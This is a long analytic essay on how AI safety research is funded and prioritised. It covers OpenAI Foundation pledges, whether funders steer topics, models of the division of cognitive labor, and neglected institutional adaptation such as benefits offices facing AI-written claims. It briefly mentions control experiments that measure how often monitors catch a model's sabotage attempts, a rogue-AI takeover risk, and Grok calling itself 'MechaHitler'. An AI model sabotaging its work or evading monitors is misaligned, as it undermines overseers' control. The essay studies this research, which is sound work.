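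The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, is the first very large funder in this group to make the labor market a separate funding area. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. That May, Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* announced an initial commitment of $250 million to jobs and economic impact.

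The $250 million the Foundation committed in May is separate from the $250 million in the table. The table's figure is an outside estimate of what the Foundation will give to AI safety in 2026, based on the $130 million in grants it had announced by the summer and its plan for $1 billion across all causes. The May commitment is the Foundation's own pledge, covers a different subject and has no end date.

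Some of the pledge would pay for institutional adaptation as defined here. Siddarth and Zaremba want better public statistics on employment, wages and how firms reorganize around AI. They propose easier access to unemployment insurance, broader insurance against lost wages, and investment in governments' ability to deliver these programs. They acknowledge that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed, and ask that programs be judged by whether people end up in better and more stable work.

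Other parts of the pledge fit the definition less well. The Foundation wants to study sovereign wealth funds and new taxes on capital, so that people hold a lasting stake in the gains from AI. Such measures could reduce harm if wages collapsed, but their main purpose is to share wealth. The pledge also covers AI tools that help people with legal or financial questions, which would spread the technology further. Even if the Foundation pays out the full $250 million, research on adaptation will receive only part of it.

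The Foundation has paid out much less than the sums it has announced, though the gap is closing. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this seems to be the $40.5 million it announced for community nonprofits that December. Fortune (2026) reported that this money was for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid several hundred million dollars. These totals cover all of its programs, so they may include some money from the economic pledge.

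Most of the grant money the OpenAI Foundation has publicly described went to work other than studying how institutions adapt to AI. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes these as unrestricted grants for groups that want to explore how AI could help the people they serve. The foundation also announced a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use AI in public services. Participating cities may learn something about how their agencies need to change, but the direct effect is wider use of AI.

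Siddarth and Zaremba had promised the first economic initiatives for later in 2026. At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page listed three priority programs: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. None of the six latest posts on the page announced a grant from the economic pledge.

The OpenAI Foundation's "resilience" program is also narrower than the word suggests. *Resilience in the age of AI* divides it into biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Better outbreak detection would count as adaptation, since it reduces the harm from a pathogen without changing the model that helped design it. But model safety is already the field's most common kind of research, so counting the whole program as adaptation would overstate the change in priorities.

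Pledges should be counted separately from payments because a funder can lose its money before paying it out. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the wealth of a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022. Its recorded grants to named AI safety recipients came to $18.7 million before the exchange collapsed that November. The OpenAI Foundation is far richer and has already paid out more than the FTX fund did. But almost all of its $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 was shares in OpenAI and rights to more of them, so its giving also depends on the value of one company.

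There are also smaller programs. Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for community-led projects, with labor and the economy as one of its three areas. OpenAI itself, rather than the Foundation, chose 14 organizations for grants in 2026. *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes one recipient, a team in Singapore that is using spending data from 1.5 million South Koreans to build a tool that predicts how people respond to government policies such as cash handouts. A finance ministry could use such a tool to prepare for job losses, so this is a fairly pure case of research on adaptation.

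### Do funders cause the split?

Research on adaptation may be scarce because funders prefer research on models, and researchers study what they can get funded. The concentration of money makes this plausible. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly three quarters of the 2025 total in the table, and the three largest funders are forecast to supply 90% of the 2026 total. If a few people at these foundations think institutions can adapt on their own, a researcher who disagrees has few other places in the field to apply for funding.

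The published calls also lean toward research on models. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, aims to make AI models safer and to support independent, standardized evaluations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. OpenAI's fellowship for outside researchers prioritizes research on overseeing AI agents and on severe misuse, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). Fellowships may steer research more than ordinary grants do, because they reach people who have not yet chosen a subject. A graduate student who spends a year studying how to oversee agents will probably write the next proposal on that too.

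All of this shows what funders want. To show that their money steers research, one would have to find topics on which research grew because of earlier funding.

AI control is the best example. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, and the FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million. Redwood had set out a research agenda on control by 2023, and publications on the topic picked up after the grants began. Without this money, the research might have started much later. But when the grants began, Redwood was a new organization and the agenda did not yet exist in its later form, so the donors seem to have backed a group of people who settled on the topic later.

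For evaluations, by contrast, the large sums followed research that had already attracted the attention of governments. The nonprofit now called METR began in 2022 and was testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities by 2023. The dataset has no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million since then, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025.

Some topics grew with almost no recorded grants. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. A keyword search found 25 preprints on this and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, but the dataset has no grants for it. Companies adopted the method because it improved their products, so they had their own reason to pay for it.

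People who doubt that money steers research often point to interpretability. Preprints on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset has only about $1 million in grants for it across all years. That works out to about 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field average.

This comparison mostly shows that the grants data are incomplete. The 2025 headcount lists 122 people at organizations labeled as interpretability, including all 40 of the technical staff it lists for Anthropic. If each earned $100,000 a year, $1 million would pay them all for about a month. Nearly all of the money for this work must therefore come from companies, universities, investors and general grants that the dataset doesn't assign to a topic. The interpretability company Goodfire alone raised $50 million from investors. Philanthropic grants can't explain why interpretability is popular, but other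 funding may.

A tally of 954 safety papers from 2026 is stronger evidence against the funding explanation. Only 150 of them, or 16%, had backing from a safety organization or safety funder on the tally's list. Even if safety funders had redirected all 150 to the study of institutions, at least five in six papers could still have been about something else. The tally would probably miss some indirect influence, such as a fellowship that an author held two years earlier. But funders could have caused most of the split in papers only if the influence it missed were several times larger than the influence it recorded.

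Safety research kept growing after the FTX Future Fund, a large donor, collapsed. A search that counts each preprint once found 427 safety preprints in 2022, 890 in 2023 and 2,191 in 2024. But the collapse is a poor test of whether research depends on philanthropic money, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which drew many new researchers to the subject, and other funders soon gave more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42.3 million in 2023, more than double its total for the year before. One can conclude at most that the field as a whole didn't depend on any one donor. A small topic with a single donor could have disappeared without visibly changing the preprint totals.

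Governance funding is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, which is that funders only care about technical research. By 2023, governance received 43% of the money in the two categories, and the non-technical staff had grown almost fivefold in three years. Foundations and governments paid for most of those people. When funders decided that rules for AI developers mattered, organizations working on them multiplied.

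Funding probably influences research on some topics more than others. Companies and computer science departments already have reasons to pay for research on models, and much of it would continue without money from safety foundations. Governance research has far fewer such sponsors, and research on preparing courts or employment offices for AI may have even fewer within the safety field. A decision by two or three foundations could plausibly determine how much work gets done on those topics, but it would barely change the number of interpretability papers.

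If that is right, more money for adaptation should produce more research on it, provided enough people want to do the work. The response to OpenAI's grant program is mildly encouraging. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*, the company chose 14 recipients from more than 400 applications, or about 3.5%. One grant went to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, for an international system to share information about biological threats from AI. The call covered many subjects and some applications were surely weak, so we can't tell from these figures how many good proposals on adaptation go unfunded. But if even one in ten of the rejected applications deserved support, the program turned away more than twice as many good projects as it funded.

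## When a small share amounts to neglect

Between 1% and 4% of safety papers at AI conferences concern policy, law or labor. Critics who call this neglect could mean that safety researchers do little work on how institutions adapt to AI, that nobody does enough of it, or that safety researchers in particular should do more. These figures support only the first claim.

Suppose that safety researchers publish ten papers a year on how employment offices should prepare for AI, and labor economists publish a thousand. The safety field's share is tiny, but employment offices may already have all the advice they can use. If the economists publish only ten, there is probably too little research. Even then, the best remedy may be to recruit more economists, who know how unemployment insurance works and how to get payroll records. An interpretability researcher who switched subjects would need years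 to catch up, and would leave behind work that few other people can do.

A question is neglected if it gets less work, across all fields, than the value of additional work warrants. The claim that safety researchers should make up the shortfall needs further evidence that they would do more good there than in their present work, and that economists, lawyers or civil servants are not better placed to do it.

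### The division-of-labor defense

The paper counts may not show neglect, since safety researchers can concentrate on models while economists study labor markets and lawyers study law. This argument assumes that researchers spread out sensibly across problems without anyone directing them. Philosophers of science have modeled when that happens.

Kitcher (1990), in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether the choice that is rational for each scientist can be bad for the scientific community. Suppose ten scientists want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If all ten use the more promising method, they have a 60% chance of success. Each additional scientist helps less, so six would already have a 52% chance, and the other four would have a 35% chance with the less promising method. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least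 one works is 1 − (0.48 × 0.65), or about 69%. The community does better when the scientists split up, but scientists who each consider only which method is more likely to work will all choose the same one.

Ambition can solve this problem. Suppose the team that succeeds wins a prize, and each of its members is equally likely to get the credit. If all ten scientists use the better method, each has a 6% chance at the prize. If one of them would have a 12% chance working alone on the other method, that scientist does better by switching. More will follow until the odds are about equal, which in this example happens with six on the better method and four on the other (52 / 6 = 8.7% and 35 / 4 = 8.8%). Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. On this account, scientific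 reward schemes are ways to allocate resources among research programs, and this custom does so especially efficiently.

These models partly support the defense, since they show that a good division of labor can leave a subject with a small minority of researchers. But they assume a shared reward. Kitcher's scientists all want the same discovery, so someone who takes the unpopular route still competes for the same credit. A researcher who works out how a benefits office can handle twice as many claims gets no credit for preventing an AI catastrophe, and a machine learning conference would probably reject the paper, so no shared reward draws people from the crowded subject to the less studied one.

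The models also assume that scientists know how many others are working on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Weisberg, in a project description also titled *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave in qualitatively different ways. Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon concluded that the models are too fragile to show that the priority rule secures the best division of labor. There is even less reason to expect the rule to do so between fields whose researchers publish in different journals and seldom read each other's work.

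Sociologists of science, notably Scott Frickel and David Hess, use the term "undone science" for research that nobody funds or finishes although people outside the research world, such as patients or residents near a factory, say they need it. This suggests looking at who wants an answer and whether they can pay for it. An AI company can hire red-teamers to find out how its model fails, but people waiting for a disability payment can't hire anyone to study the delays. Still, a group may ask for research that would be of little use or that somebody has already done under another name, so these requests suggest neglect but don't prove it.

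### What economists write about AI

Economists write a great deal about AI. The July 20 issue of New Economics Papers (2026), a service that lists new working papers by subject, included 28 papers on AI. Silva and Oduro found 27 policy and strategy papers in six years of safety research at conferences.

Much of this literature has little to do with institutions, though. The New Economics Papers issue of June 15 has fifteen papers, and the first five are about using AI as a research tool, for tasks such as sorting survey answers or coding occupations. The July issue opens with three papers on how language models give advice or make judgments. The next two concern institutions. One is about why universities struggle to keep AI researchers, and the other is about how AI-written code affects open-source software.

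Larger counts also combine papers about AI with papers that only use it. Marginal Revolution's *AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly* (2025) put the share of economics papers that are about AI or use it at 5%, ten times the share five years earlier. The blog credits research by Duede and colleagues. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, counted a paper as engaged with AI if its abstract contained at least one term from a list. A paper whose abstract mentions using machine learning to clean data therefore counts as much as one about layoffs caused by AI. The data end in 2022 and exclude law and sociology because coverage of those fields was uneven.

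*When AI Meets Science* (2026) tries to separate the use of AI from discussion of it by comparing the share of papers that mention AI terms with the share that apply AI methods. In the social sciences and humanities, the first share is persistently larger, so some papers must discuss AI without applying it. Some of that discussion may still be about whether scholars should adopt AI methods. A review by Bahoo, Goodell and colleagues sorted 2,231 articles on AI in economics, from 1990 to November 2024, into five streams: economic modeling, macroeconomics, stock and debt markets, prediction, and innovation. Work on jobs may fall under macroeconomics, but no stream is devoted to labor or to public institutions.

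A smaller literature assumes AI far more capable than today's. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set out nine "Grand Challenges". Some are standard subjects in economics, such as growth and income distribution. Others include who holds decision-making power, how safe the technology is, and how the economy gets through the transition. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they write that institutions, organizations and skills "are struggling to keep pace" with AI.

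The same three economists organized a conference at Stanford in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked participants to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase refers to millions of AI systems that match or exceed the best human minds in almost every field and work 10 to 100 times faster. The conference produced sixteen studies.

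Several of the studies are relevant to institutional adaptation. Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could raise money if AI eroded wages, and propose shifting taxes from labor to consumption and later taxing autonomous AI systems directly. Hadfield and Koh consider how contract law and market oversight would have to change if AI agents traded with one another. Manning and Aguirre find that 7.2 million American workers, concentrated in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed to AI and have a low capacity to adapt. Under NBER guidelines, however, the volume makes no policy recommendations, so somebody else has to turn the analysis into a plan for a tax authority or an employment office.

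The group doing this work seems to be small. Korinek, Lockwood, Stevenson, Agrawal and Gans all contributed to the NBER volume and also appear in McCourt's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, which announces another collection on transformative AI. The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) found most academic economists "oddly uninterested" in studying AI's impact and described the center of AI economics as moving out of universities. Brynjolfsson told participants at the Stanford conference that economists needed to "radically increase" their attention to AI.

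That may be starting to change. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'We are driving in the fog'* that more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI and build institutions to steer it. Signing a statement takes little effort, so this is better evidence that economists see a gap than that they are filling it.

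Some people in AI safety want economists to work on different questions. *Economists, mobilize*, a post by a METR researcher who writes as joelbkr, urges them to study how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what policy should do about both. It treats labor and the spread of AI as central only insofar as they affect the major AI companies' productive capacity. If economists took this advice, more of them would work on AI safety, possibly leaving fewer to study employment offices.

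### What lawyers write about AI

AI is also an established subject in law. Scholastica, whose software law reviews use to handle submissions, lists "artificial intelligence" as the tenth most common keyword among articles accepted through it in 2025, one place ahead of "supreme court". Some legal scholars also assume much stronger AI. One essay in the NYU Law Review is about whether an AI's rulings should count as law even if the AI reproduces human legal reasoning perfectly. The question is interesting for legal philosophers, but answering it wouldn't help a court clerk process a large number of motions.

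Two centers connect law with AI safety. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* that it chose its subject partly because of a "clear gap in rigorous legal research" on AI. It trains legal researchers, so it has an interest in there being a gap. Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) introduce the other, the Center for Law & AI Risk, in *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*. Their research agenda grew out of a 2023 workshop of more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists.

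The agenda has 64 questions, most of them about controlling AI systems and the companies that build them. Examples include whether training a frontier model should require a license, and whether the government would owe compensation for an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. A few touch on other institutions, including one about which agencies are best placed to understand the technology. The agenda has no heading for employment law or civil procedure, and none of its questions is about how a court should cope with more cases than it can hear. Arbel and colleagues call the list preliminary and say it reflects a small group at a single meeting, but it still shows which legal problems came to mind when lawyers met with safety researchers.

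*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) goes further, exploring how legal rules, principles and methods could help specify how AI systems should act and make them comply. Both projects may be worthwhile, but they weaken the division-of-labor defense because lawyers who join the safety field seem to take up its existing subjects, which adds nothing to the study of courts and agencies.

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an essay in the online magazine Lawfare, Nagar and Eaves (2026) claim that "few have analyzed how AI interacts with institutions". They compare AI to the Black Death, which made labor scarce across Europe. In the West, workers gained power and feudalism weakened, while in the East, lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger. Small differences between institutions before the shock led to large differences afterwards, and Nagar and Eaves expect AI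 to have a similar effect.

They offer no count, and they name exceptions, including work on how AI could strengthen or erode the legitimacy of states. The broad claim is hard to reconcile with the NBER volume. Their narrower claim, that little work treats AI as a turning point whose effects depend on a country's existing institutions, is more plausible, although a specialist in economic history could easily know of work they missed.

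### Does the future of work belong in AI safety?

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety researchers should do more about AI's effects on work. They say the field concentrates on misuse and existential risk, but that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's agency and economic dignity at work.

They describe six risks. Companies rush to release systems and leave society to deal with the consequences later. Automation favors skilled workers and displaces others. A few firms keep most of the gains, and poorer countries come to depend on foreign technology. Students learn less when they lean on AI, and companies train models on creative work without paying fairly for it.

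Hazra and colleagues base their account of job insecurity on a standard economic theory in which people save in good years and borrow in lean ones to keep their standard of living fairly steady. This works when people can roughly predict what they will earn. If AI makes careers unpredictable, workers at risk will save more as a precaution and tie their spending to their current pay. They also cite a study that found 21% fewer online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared.

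Their first recommendation is better unemployment insurance, stronger safety nets and retraining, which would all be institutional adaptation. Several others concern what developers do, such as opening their training data, watermarking AI output and paying royalties to creators.

Hazra and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI safety should cover only catastrophic risks. They reply with Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up until society breaks down. They place their own concerns in the accumulative group. They write that inequality and impaired learning could add to polarization, with "cascading dynamics leading to catastrophic transitions".

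Hazra and colleagues don't explain how falling pay for illustrators and programmers would lead to polarization, how polarization would disable a government, or why the government could not recover. They compare these effects to the industrial revolution, which brought many workers long hardship but did not end human control over society. A more plausible route to catastrophe is that people could lose influence over society, perhaps permanently, once it no longer needs their labor. Hazra and colleagues give this idea one sentence in their introduction, citing Kulveit and colleagues.

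The paper therefore makes a reasonable case for a serious harm, in which many people lose income and security, but it does not establish a catastrophic risk. The harm may still fall within AI safety if the field is defined to cover any serious harm from advanced AI. But the paper doesn't show that safety researchers should be the ones to study it, since much of its theory and evidence comes from economists. Hazra and colleagues also raise the objection that markets will create new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation, but say little in reply except that firms are now automating in haste.

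### Call centers and benefit offices

Call centers are a good case for the division-of-labor defense. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It also found that half of the workers who left call centers in the middle-income countries it studied moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

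Economists are tracking similar changes elsewhere. Brynjolfsson's group and the payroll company ADP run a dashboard that, according to Lichtenberg, follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but said an AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%.

An AI safety researcher would add little to these measurements. But labor economists don't agree on which jobs are exposed to AI. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of Apollo Global Management, compared five measures of exposure. The measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, including telemarketing. Measures that estimate what AI could do are systematically higher than those that record what workers use it for. People who test models for a living could help narrow these differences, and might give a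 year or two of warning about which tasks will be exposed next. This would take a handful of specialists working with economists, and the rest of the safety field could continue its current work.

It is much less clear who should study AI-written filings. Weyl and colleagues warn of a flood of them in the courts, and a benefits office could face the same problem. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 claims a week and receives 950. AI makes claims easier to write, and the number rises by 20%, to 1,140. The backlog then grows by 140 claims a week and reaches 7,280 after a year, which is more than seven weeks of work. Many of the new claims may be valid and come from people who used to find the forms too hard.

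Each remedy falls to a different profession. An economist might suggest a filing fee, which would deter the poorest claimants first. A computer scientist might build a detector for AI-written text, but Hazra and colleagues say detection becomes impossible once someone has fine-tuned the model, and fine-tuning cost under $50 when they wrote. In any case, a machine-written claim can be true. If the office let an AI system sort the claims, it would need an administrative lawyer. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that AI systems that control access to benefits strain due process doctrines, which presuppose human decision-makers. The office could also hire more staff, if the legislature pays for them.

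No field has an obvious reason to put these pieces together, and the claimants can't commission the research, so this is a better candidate for neglect than call centers. But nobody seems to have counted the existing work, and some of it may be in court administrators' reports that academics never see. Safety researchers who test AI agents could help by measuring how well the agents complete disability claims and how many they can file in a day, which an office would want to know before choosing a remedy. They would have no special insight, though, into how long a claimant should have to wait for a hearing.

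## Why measurable problems attract researchers

Researchers may do little research on how a benefits office handles a flood of AI-written claims, partly because nobody could quickly tell whether the research had helped. People in AI safety call a problem "legible" when others can see it and judge the work on it. The term covers two properties. The first is whether anyone can measure progress. For example, a team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can count refusals before and after the training. The second is whether decision-makers, such as company leaders and ministers, can see that the problem exists.

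Measurability mainly affects which problems researchers choose to study, while visibility mainly affects what companies and governments do about them. A problem can be visible but hard to measure, or measurable but hard to see. Every minister can see mass layoffs, but it takes years to learn whether a retraining scheme helped the people who lost their jobs. An auditor could recheck a sample of disability claims and count how many valid ones the office had rejected, but the minister may not know that the number is rising.

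### From quick feedback to careers

A team can send a model 500 dangerous requests, retrain it and send them again. If refusals rise from 80% to 95%, the team knows within days that the change is far too large to be chance. It would take much longer to study a state law extending unemployment insurance to workers whose hours shrink as AI takes over their tasks. The legislature has to pass the law, the unemployment office has to change its procedures, and researchers have to follow claimants for a year or more. If a recession arrives in the meantime, they may never separate its effects from the law's. A doctoral student could run a hundred experiments on models before graduating, but perhaps only one study of the law.

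In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard use similar reasoning to explain why some AI risks get more attention than others. They call a threat "tangible" if people can identify it in a text or image, as they can with violent content. A user's gradual loss of skill is less tangible, because researchers might have to follow many conversations to detect it. They add that pressure to publish draws academics to problems where they can expect progress. They admit that their list of causes, which also includes regulation and company incentives, relies heavily on their own perception.

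Their paper counts only partly fit this explanation. Harmful content is one of their clearest examples of a tangible threat, but it has fewer papers than each of the other three established risk areas they track. Information hazards, which in their scheme are mainly factual errors and misinformation, are one of the two largest areas, even though they say such errors can require elaborate fact-checking. Tangibility may help explain why so few papers study deskilling, but it doesn't explain how the other areas rank.

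Conferences strengthen the preference for quick measurements. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes how mainstream AI research came to judge progress by shared benchmarks and leaderboards. Navaie argues that rewards for novelty and rapid publication favor better average performance, whereas safety depends on rare and extreme failures. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but one of the remaining failures could be catastrophic.

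In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. All four were about red-teaming or robustness, where attacks are the subject. A sample of ten papers with one coder is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers who study models also tend to report averages. Nearly all the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted use automated metrics, so reviewers are used to judging them. Most of those reviewers would have nothing familiar to compare with a study of how clerks handle AI-written claims.

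Conferences can explain only part of the appeal of measurable problems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies and nonprofits, whose staff presumably depend less on conference papers than academics do.

Training programs may matter more. MATS is a ten-week fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. The conference tracker *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* credits it as the lead organization on 48 safety papers, more than any other. Its largest track is for people who mainly use machine learning engineering. Fellows run experiments on models, and mentors plan each project to produce something concrete, such as a paper, a set of tests or a software tool. A fellow can test a monitoring method on a model in ten weeks, but the effects of a statute take much longer to observe.

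MATS also has tracks for policy and governance, strategy and biosecurity, among others, and only applicants for the empirical track take its coding test. But when it invited policy professionals to apply in 2026, it particularly encouraged people with backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, US-China relations, biosecurity and nuclear policy. Someone who had run an employment office could have applied, but would have matched none of these.

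Anthropic runs a similar fellowship that requires fluency in Python programming. More than 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received full-time job offers from the company. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists five tracks for the next round, including one on economics and policy, but still gives strong Python as the main technical requirement. Few court administrators could meet that requirement, though many labor economists could.

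Employers want much the same skills. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations most wanted "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments within an established research agenda. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), the previous report in the series, had found high demand for such people at the leading AI companies. Interviewees on the governance side complained instead that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy is made. One would expect this if a system that trains experimenters also supplied policy staff. But MATS held fewer interviews about governance roles, so the evidence is thin.

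It is less clear that publishing advances careers. MATS advertises more than 215 publications, 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of its papers have at least 59 citations each. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts, calls applicants' publication records the most consistent signal for reviewers to use. It also found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of them. The program may have been selecting for a skill that its research didn't need, or nearly everyone it admitted may have coded well enough that the remaining differences in skill had little effect on their work.

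The people MATS interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a trusted colleague's endorsement, than to publications. Careers in the field therefore seem to depend on mentors at least as much as on papers. This may also steer newcomers toward studying models, because so many mentors work on them. A newcomer who spends a summer studying disability claims may do excellent work without earning an endorsement from anyone an AI safety employer knows.

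### The streetlight effect

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) argues that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months of support. Alice works on how to extract a model's knowledge even when the available evidence is misleading. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers. He produces small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.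 They can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but not whether that progress makes a catastrophe less likely.

Grant renewals could shift a field toward easy problems even if nobody changes their opinion about which problems matter. Suppose 50 people start on easy problems and 50 on hard ones. Each year, 90% of the first group and 30% of the second have enough results to win another grant, and the rest leave the field. After three years, about 36 people are still working on the easy problems and one on the hard ones.

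Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. Newcomers who notice a hard problem see no way to begin, so they switch to something easier and then find a reason why the easier work is useful. This explanation is hard to test, because a skeptic can dismiss any reason a researcher gives as a rationalization.

Wentworth assumes that the field is searching in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. A later reviewer of the essay replied that much of this supposed streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that most of the essay expresses one person's taste for physics-style approaches. Wentworth's proposal to recruit people with roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc lends some support to the second criticism.

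The selection argument in Wentworth's essay also applies to research on institutions. Someone who spends three months learning how a benefits office works may learn a great deal and still have nothing to show a funder. The hard problems in the essay itself concern models, though, and solving them wouldn't prepare a court for AI. In his story, Alice ends up in governance because she failed at something else.

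### Can solving a visible problem do harm?

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until it is solved. One example is a model that would help terrorists build a biological weapon on request. If a problem is illegible, leaders may allow deployment without a solution because they don't know they need one.

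Dai argues that work on the visible problems could therefore do harm. Suppose a company won't release a very powerful system until it has solved a visible problem, which it expects to do in 2034. By 2032, researchers will have solved a second problem that the company doesn't know about, so the system comes out in 2034 with both problems solved. If extra researchers solve the visible problem by 2030, the company releases the system two years before anyone has solved the hidden one. If they instead persuade the company that the hidden problem is real, it waits for both solutions. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, and that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative expected value.

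In this model, the release date depends only on when the last visible problem is solved. If the company were also waiting for a solution to a third problem, due in 2035, solving the first one early would not change the release date. So even if Dai is right about how leaders behave, most work on visible problems might do no harm.

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after a scandal over its chatbot Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler". Another cited the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, arguing that a poor version would be very unlikely to delay a release, so improving it makes the model safer without bringing the release forward. Dai answered that the argument still holds for whichever problems really would delay deployment.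 This keeps the argument valid, but it may then apply to very few problems.

Dai also reconstructs a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings. On this view, researchers may need to solve visible problems before hidden ones, because aligning today's models may give them the knowledge they need to align systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Wentworth replied that a bigger worry than lost time is that solutions to visible problems often make the hidden ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example. Someone else argued that the best time to work on a problem is once it is visible, because researchers can then test their ideas.

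Some of Dai's hidden problems concern institutions. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), lists the risk that very capable AI systems will coordinate so well that larger organizations gain an advantage and power becomes concentrated. Other institutional problems are well known. Newspapers often cover job losses, for example.

But a problem can be public knowledge without affecting a model's release date. The people who decide whether to release the model don't have to process disability claims, and a company is unlikely to wait for benefits offices to catch up. If solving the model's visible problems leads the company to release it sooner, those offices have less time to prepare, even if ministers know about the backlog.

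### Does measurability explain the split?

If researchers avoid what they can't measure, they should also neglect hard-to-measure questions about models. Some evidence suggests they do, since very few conference papers are about AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) or agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealized agents).

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports a large historical shift in the same direction. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the events it recorded for 2005 to 2013 to 6% for 2024 to 2026, when technical safety made up about 60%. But those shares represent six of nine events in the first period and about five of about 82 in the last, excluding grants. The dataset also covers recent years in more detail. It is better evidence that technical work grew quickly than that researchers abandoned theory.

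AI control and biological risk are also rare topics at conferences, even though researchers can measure them well. They can count how often a monitor catches a model's attempts at sabotage in a control experiment, and test whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory trial. But control is a young topic, and people who study biological weapons have good reasons not to publish everything, so the rarity of these topics is weak evidence about whether measurable problems attract researchers.

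The idea that measurable problems attract researchers needs revising to account for interpretability, the largest topic, because it is still unclear how much this research will help make very powerful models safe. But a researcher can run an experiment on a model's internals in a day and write a paper about the result. Researchers seem to be attracted to quick results they can show to others, even if nobody can measure how much the work reduces risk.

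Plentiful data isn't enough to attract AI safety researchers to a problem. Economists already use payroll records to track AI's effects on jobs, but few safety researchers study employment, probably because they lack the right training, access to the records and colleagues who would be interested in the results. Benefits offices also record how long claims take, but no obvious group of researchers has formed to study that data.

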